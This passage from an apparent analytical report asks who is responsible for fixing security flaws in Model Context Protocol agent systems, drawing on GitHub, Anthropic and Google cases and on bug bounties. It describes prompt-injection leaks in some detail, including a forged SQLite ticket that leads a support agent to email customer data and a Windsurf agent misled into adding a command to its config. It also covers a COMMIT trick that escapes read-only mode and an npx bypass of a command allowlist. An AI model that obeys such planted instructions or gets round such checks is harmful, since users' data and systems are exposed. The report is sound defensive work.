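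The reports are also one-sided. Noma sells access control and monitoring for agents, and Novee builds agents that automatically test other companies' security, so both benefit when customers worry about built-in defences. Guan worked with university researchers, but he too published a successful attack, and successful attacks alone can't show how often the defences hold. Still, there is little reason to doubt that the leaks happened, because Noma left its test open for inspection, and Anthropic and Google gave flaws in their own products severity ratings of 9.4 and 10.0.

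A rule about private data would not have covered all of these leaks. GitHub's secrecy labels follow data from private repositories, so a rule based on them would let an agent publish an API key it found on the machine where it runs, unless the platform labelled such keys too. Keeping the keys off that machine is simpler.

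## Who is expected to fix the flaw

People expect the maker of a faulty program to release a patch. Once somebody calls a leak "architectural", it is much less clear who should fix it, and companies have used the word for opposite purposes. Invariant Labs used it to argue that the leak had to be fixed in the agent system. GitHub used the word when it first closed Guan's report about stolen credentials. OX Security, which sells software for securing code, used it in April 2026 to blame Anthropic for a design decision and demand a change.

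*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of central accountability around the Model Context Protocol. It reports that many vendors leave it to end users, or to the companies that build the software into other products, to harden it. There are often several such companies. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that one deployment can cross the boundaries of several organisations.

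### What the protocol asks of whom

The Model Context Protocol specification comes closest to stating who is responsible for what. The table combines its current page on tools with its authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Validate a tool's inputs and sanitize its outputs | Tool server | Binding |
| Control access and limit how often tools run | Tool server | Binding |
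| Check that a token is meant for this server | Tool server | Binding |
| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Agent application | Binding |
| Distrust a tool's notes about its own behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server | Agent application | Binding |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Agent application | Recommended |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending it | Agent application | Recommended |

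Invariant Labs wanted the flaw fixed in the agent system, but the specification makes the application's main safeguards against leaks optional and requires the server to sanitize what it returns. Taken literally, that requirement would make the server responsible for sanitizing the planted GitHub issue.

The duty is vague, though. The specification's only instruction is "Sanitize tool outputs", with no test for whether a server has done so. Removing hidden characters might count, but it would have left the pacman issue intact. Nobody knows how to sanitize a politely worded request to read some README files, except by withholding it. Zhang and colleagues found no sanitization in most of the tools whose code they read, so many developers either ignore the rule or think it refers to something else.

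The token rules are clearer but wouldn't have helped in the GitHub case. They prevent someone from using a token at a server it wasn't meant for, but the agent used its token at the intended server.

The security guidance in the November edition of Model Context Protocol (2025) also covers a different kind of confused deputy, involving proxy servers that relay requests to another company's service. A user who has approved such a connection before may still have a cookie recording that consent. If the user clicks an attacker's link, the service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. Proxy servers must therefore obtain consent separately for each application. This rule specifies both the fix and who must make it, whereas for an agent misled by text the standard has only the vague duty to sanitize and the optional prompts.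 Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) reports that the protocol's maintainers updated the guidance on 28 July 2026.

According to the overview in Model Context Protocol (2025), users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". A standard can require developers to display a dialog but can't ensure that users understand it, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. The overview also bars applications from passing data elsewhere without the user's consent. If clicking "Always Allow" counts as consent, an application can leak data without breaking that rule.

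#### The end of sessions

A change in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes it harder for a tool server to stop a leak that takes several calls. To apply a rule such as one repository per session, a server has to know which calls belong together. Servers reached over the web could previously use a session number for this, but the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists such sessions as removed.

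A server that needs to link one call to the next now issues a label, which the model passes back in later calls. This works for a shopping cart, the specification's example, but it is a poor basis for a security rule because a model under an attacker's influence could request a new label. The server could instead group calls by the user's credential, but it would then mix up conversations the user meant to keep apart. The agent application doesn't have this problem because it holds the whole conversation.

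According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the revision shifts critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Akamai, which sells security services, says the revision ends the hijacking of protocol sessions but warns that applications must now protect the stored information themselves.

The revision also gives employers a larger role. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, outside the message body, and a server can have selected arguments copied there too. Once someone has written a policy on which calls to block, a company's gateway can block them without opening the message. Adversa AI concludes that companies can now enforce policy at the gateway.

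### A database flaw in archived code

People can disagree about who should fix a flaw even when the flaw is common and the fix is known. Anthropic published a tool server for SQLite, a small database program, as an example for developers. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the server inserted input directly into database commands, a mistake that parameterised queries prevent.

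In the security company's demonstration, a support agent works through customers' tickets using this server:

1. An attacker submits a ticket whose text ends the database command early and adds a second one.
2. The second command creates another ticket, which contains instructions for the agent and has the status "open".
3. Because of that status, the forged ticket skips any screening of pending tickets.
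4. The agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

A patch would stop the attacker from forging the second ticket, but anyone could still write the same instructions in an ordinary ticket and hope the screening misses them, which is the problem Supabase had. So the server's maker could easily fix part of this leak, but not all of it.

Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope". Anthropic had archived the code on 29 May, and Trend Micro acknowledges that Anthropic had clearly marked it as unsuitable for production. But people had already copied the project more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro thinks many of the copies are probably in live use, although it has no count of them.

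Anthropic's position is defensible for sample code that carried a warning. A patch also wouldn't have fixed existing copies until their owners applied it. But without an official patch, each owner had to find Trend Micro's instructions and follow them.

Anthropic's server for PostgreSQL, a larger database program, had a similar history. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that it was meant to let agents read a database without changing it. The server ran the agent's query inside a read-only transaction. But a query that began with the command COMMIT closed the transaction, and the commands after it could delete the whole database.

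A researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release. Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which had its own version of the server, received and released the patch on 9 April. Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but didn't release a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. The excuse about old copies doesn't apply here, because a new release would have protected anyone who installed the package afterwards.

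Anthropic did fix a server that it still maintained, the one for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The security company Cyata found several flaws in the server, and Anthropic fixed them in a December 2025 release, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. Whether Anthropic took responsibility for a flaw seems to have depended more on whether it still maintained the server than on how dangerous the flaw was.

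### Commands in the development kits

The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic is about command execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. This is a different problem from an agent publishing data it was allowed to read, although an attacker who can run commands can usually steal data too.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* examines how applications start a tool server on the same computer. The application runs a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the new program through STDIO, the standard channels for a program's text input and output. Anthropic's development kits, which programmers use to build MCP software, run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after running the command.

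This is harmless as long as the developer writes the command. In its technical account, OX Security describes products in which other people could supply it:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who visited and let them add a tool server. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow reachable from the internet.
- Letta, a platform for agents, offered only other types of connection on its settings page. Its servers still accepted a STDIO command when OX altered the request.
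- In Windsurf, a code editor, injected text led the agent to add an entry to the file that lists tool servers. The editor then ran the entry's command without asking the user.

Only the Windsurf case involved a misled model.

OX suggested that the kits accept only commands from a list the developer has prepared, or at least require the developer to switch on a setting with "unsafe" in its name. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change it and said that developers were responsible for cleaning the input. Anthropic then revised its security policy to advise care with STDIO, according to *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026).

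Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the flaw looked more like a failure to check input in individual applications than a bug in the protocol. OX's own examples mostly support him. LangFlow shouldn't have given strangers a session token, and Windsurf shouldn't have let its agent rewrite the settings without the user seeing. A developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* said that restricting the start-up command would do little to stop a malicious tool server, because its author could put the harmful code in the server.

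A list of permitted commands can also fail. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had one when OX tested it. The list included npx, which runs JavaScript packages but also has an option for running any other command. OX used that option to bypass the list in one step. OX presents this as proof that individual products can't solve the problem, but a careless list in Anthropic's kits would have created the same flaw in every product at once.

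The setting marked "unsafe" seems the better of OX's ideas. A developer would have to type the word before passing a stranger's input to the kit, and a reviewer could search for it, though the setting wouldn't stop an attack. The fix now has to happen at thousands of integration points, so Curran expects misconfigurations to persist for years.

OX estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable. The figure is hard to interpret because a product that uses the kit is vulnerable only if an outsider has a way to set the command.

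It is also somewhat unclear whom to ask for a fix. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 but still maintains the kits. The foundation is therefore responsible for changes to the standard, and Anthropic for changes to the kits. The key changes in the July revision do not include any to how applications start local servers.

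### Three ways to count a vulnerability

OX's report lists ten entries with CVE numbers, which identify flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. All ten are for products that other people built, not for Anthropic's kits, and two of the products share a number. Three of the ten had patches when OX published the report, and the developers of the others were responsible for fixing them. The catalogue records a separate flaw in each product, although OX considers them one flaw in one place.

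OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3074* (2026), a typical vulnerability record, describes an injection flaw in sqlite-mcp, a small server unrelated to Anthropic's. It lists the affected versions, the file, the function, the argument an attacker can manipulate, and the patch. Most of these fields would be blank for the GitHub leak of May 2025, because every function did what its developers intended.

Zhang and colleagues classify tools by data flow, so a tool that passes an outsider's instructions to the model is vulnerable even if no model obeys them. They reject requiring a successful attack as proof because the result depends on the wording of the attack and the model that reads it. Under that test, the same server could change from safe to vulnerable because a customer switched models.

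For the GitHub leak, each method points to a different party.

| Method | What counts as vulnerable | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| By product | No faulty version to name | Nobody |
| By data flow | The tool that returned the planted issue | GitHub |
| By successful exploit | Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop | Anthropic, which makes both |

Counting by data flow gives the most stable answer, but it can make a developer, such as the maker of a web page reader, responsible for a flaw that no patch can fix. Counting by exploit corresponds better to actual harm and gives model developers credit for their progress, but a server's maker can dismiss any report by waiting for a better model. None of the three methods counts the owner's broad token as a vulnerability, even though it made the leak possible.

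The catalogue does include some design flaws. Google published an advisory after Meged's attack on Gemini CLI and called the change an "Update to the Trust Model", according to Help Net Security. But that change was to one company's product. A leak that runs through one company's agent, another's mail server and a third's code-hosting site has no obvious owner to publish an advisory.

### Paying for each bypass

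Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, also favour faults that someone can isolate. Meged, whose successive reports to Anthropic each earned a bounty and a fix, thinks this can mislead. A company can pay generously for each report and still treat every finding as a separate matter. He told Help Net Security that paying per bypass sends a "perverse signal", because it implies that the company considers the problem closed while the underlying exposure remains. He preferred Google's title because it named the structure as what had to change.

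Meged doesn't want the payments to stop. He called them the right decision and said Anthropic had treated him well and that he saw no bad faith. There are good reasons to agree with him. Each fix closed a hole that a criminal could have used, and researchers who expect a reward have more reason to report privately. Meged also discovered through the separate reports that the flaws had a common cause. A company could keep paying for each bypass and add a larger reward for showing what several of them share.

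Bounty amounts don't follow severity very closely. For the three attacks in "Comment and Control", Google paid $1,337 and GitHub $500, Techzine reports. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10, according to an article carried by ThreatCluster. The article's writer complains that AI companies label flaws "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk" and at most add a note to the documentation, but concedes that they can't really fix some of these flaws, such as prompt injection, even if they want to. GitHub paid for a finding it had called a limitation, so a bounty doesn't always mean that a company accepts responsibility for fixing the cause.

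### What each side wants

Makers of tool servers can fairly say that they don't know what the user asked for. They also have a commercial reason to return as much data as possible, because a server that withholds half the issues is less useful than a rival that doesn't. An optional lockdown mode suits them because it lets them offer protection without imposing its drawbacks on every customer, and it leaves the choice and some of the blame with the user.

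Agent makers have more information, but they can correctly point out that the user chose the tools, supplied the access token and often turned off the approval prompts. But they are also selling an agent that works without interruption, so every blocked action makes the product look worse.

Model developers can point out that attacks now succeed much less often, and that they don't decide what people connect to their models. They benefit if customers conclude that a resistant model can safely have broad access. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make agents as well as models, so when one of them blames the application rather than the model for a leak, the same company is usually still responsible for the fix. Anthropic also wrote the protocol and published the SQLite server as an example of how to use it.

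Security firms find many of these leaks, often before criminals do. They also gain when no vendor will fix a flaw, because customers then need a way to detect it. OX announced new detection features for its platform with its report. But it had first asked Anthropic to make a free change to the kits. If the change had worked as OX claimed, it would have reduced the need for those features, so sales can't be OX's only motive.

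Users bear the loss when their data leaks. They choose which servers to combine and how much access each token grants, though they generally know least about how the parts fit together. A large company can give these decisions to a security team, but someone who builds an app by describing it to an AI probably doesn't know they are making them.

David C's advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre places responsibility on whoever designs the system around the model, but it is not binding. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency issued guidance that touches on MCP. TinyFish quotes the agency as writing that idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect, "is not directly enforced by MCP". This affects confirmation prompts because, under the July revision, a server that needs the user's approval stops the call, and the application sends it again with the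 answer. If the server had already done part of the work, such as posting a comment, it might do it twice, and the protocol leaves it to developers to prevent that.
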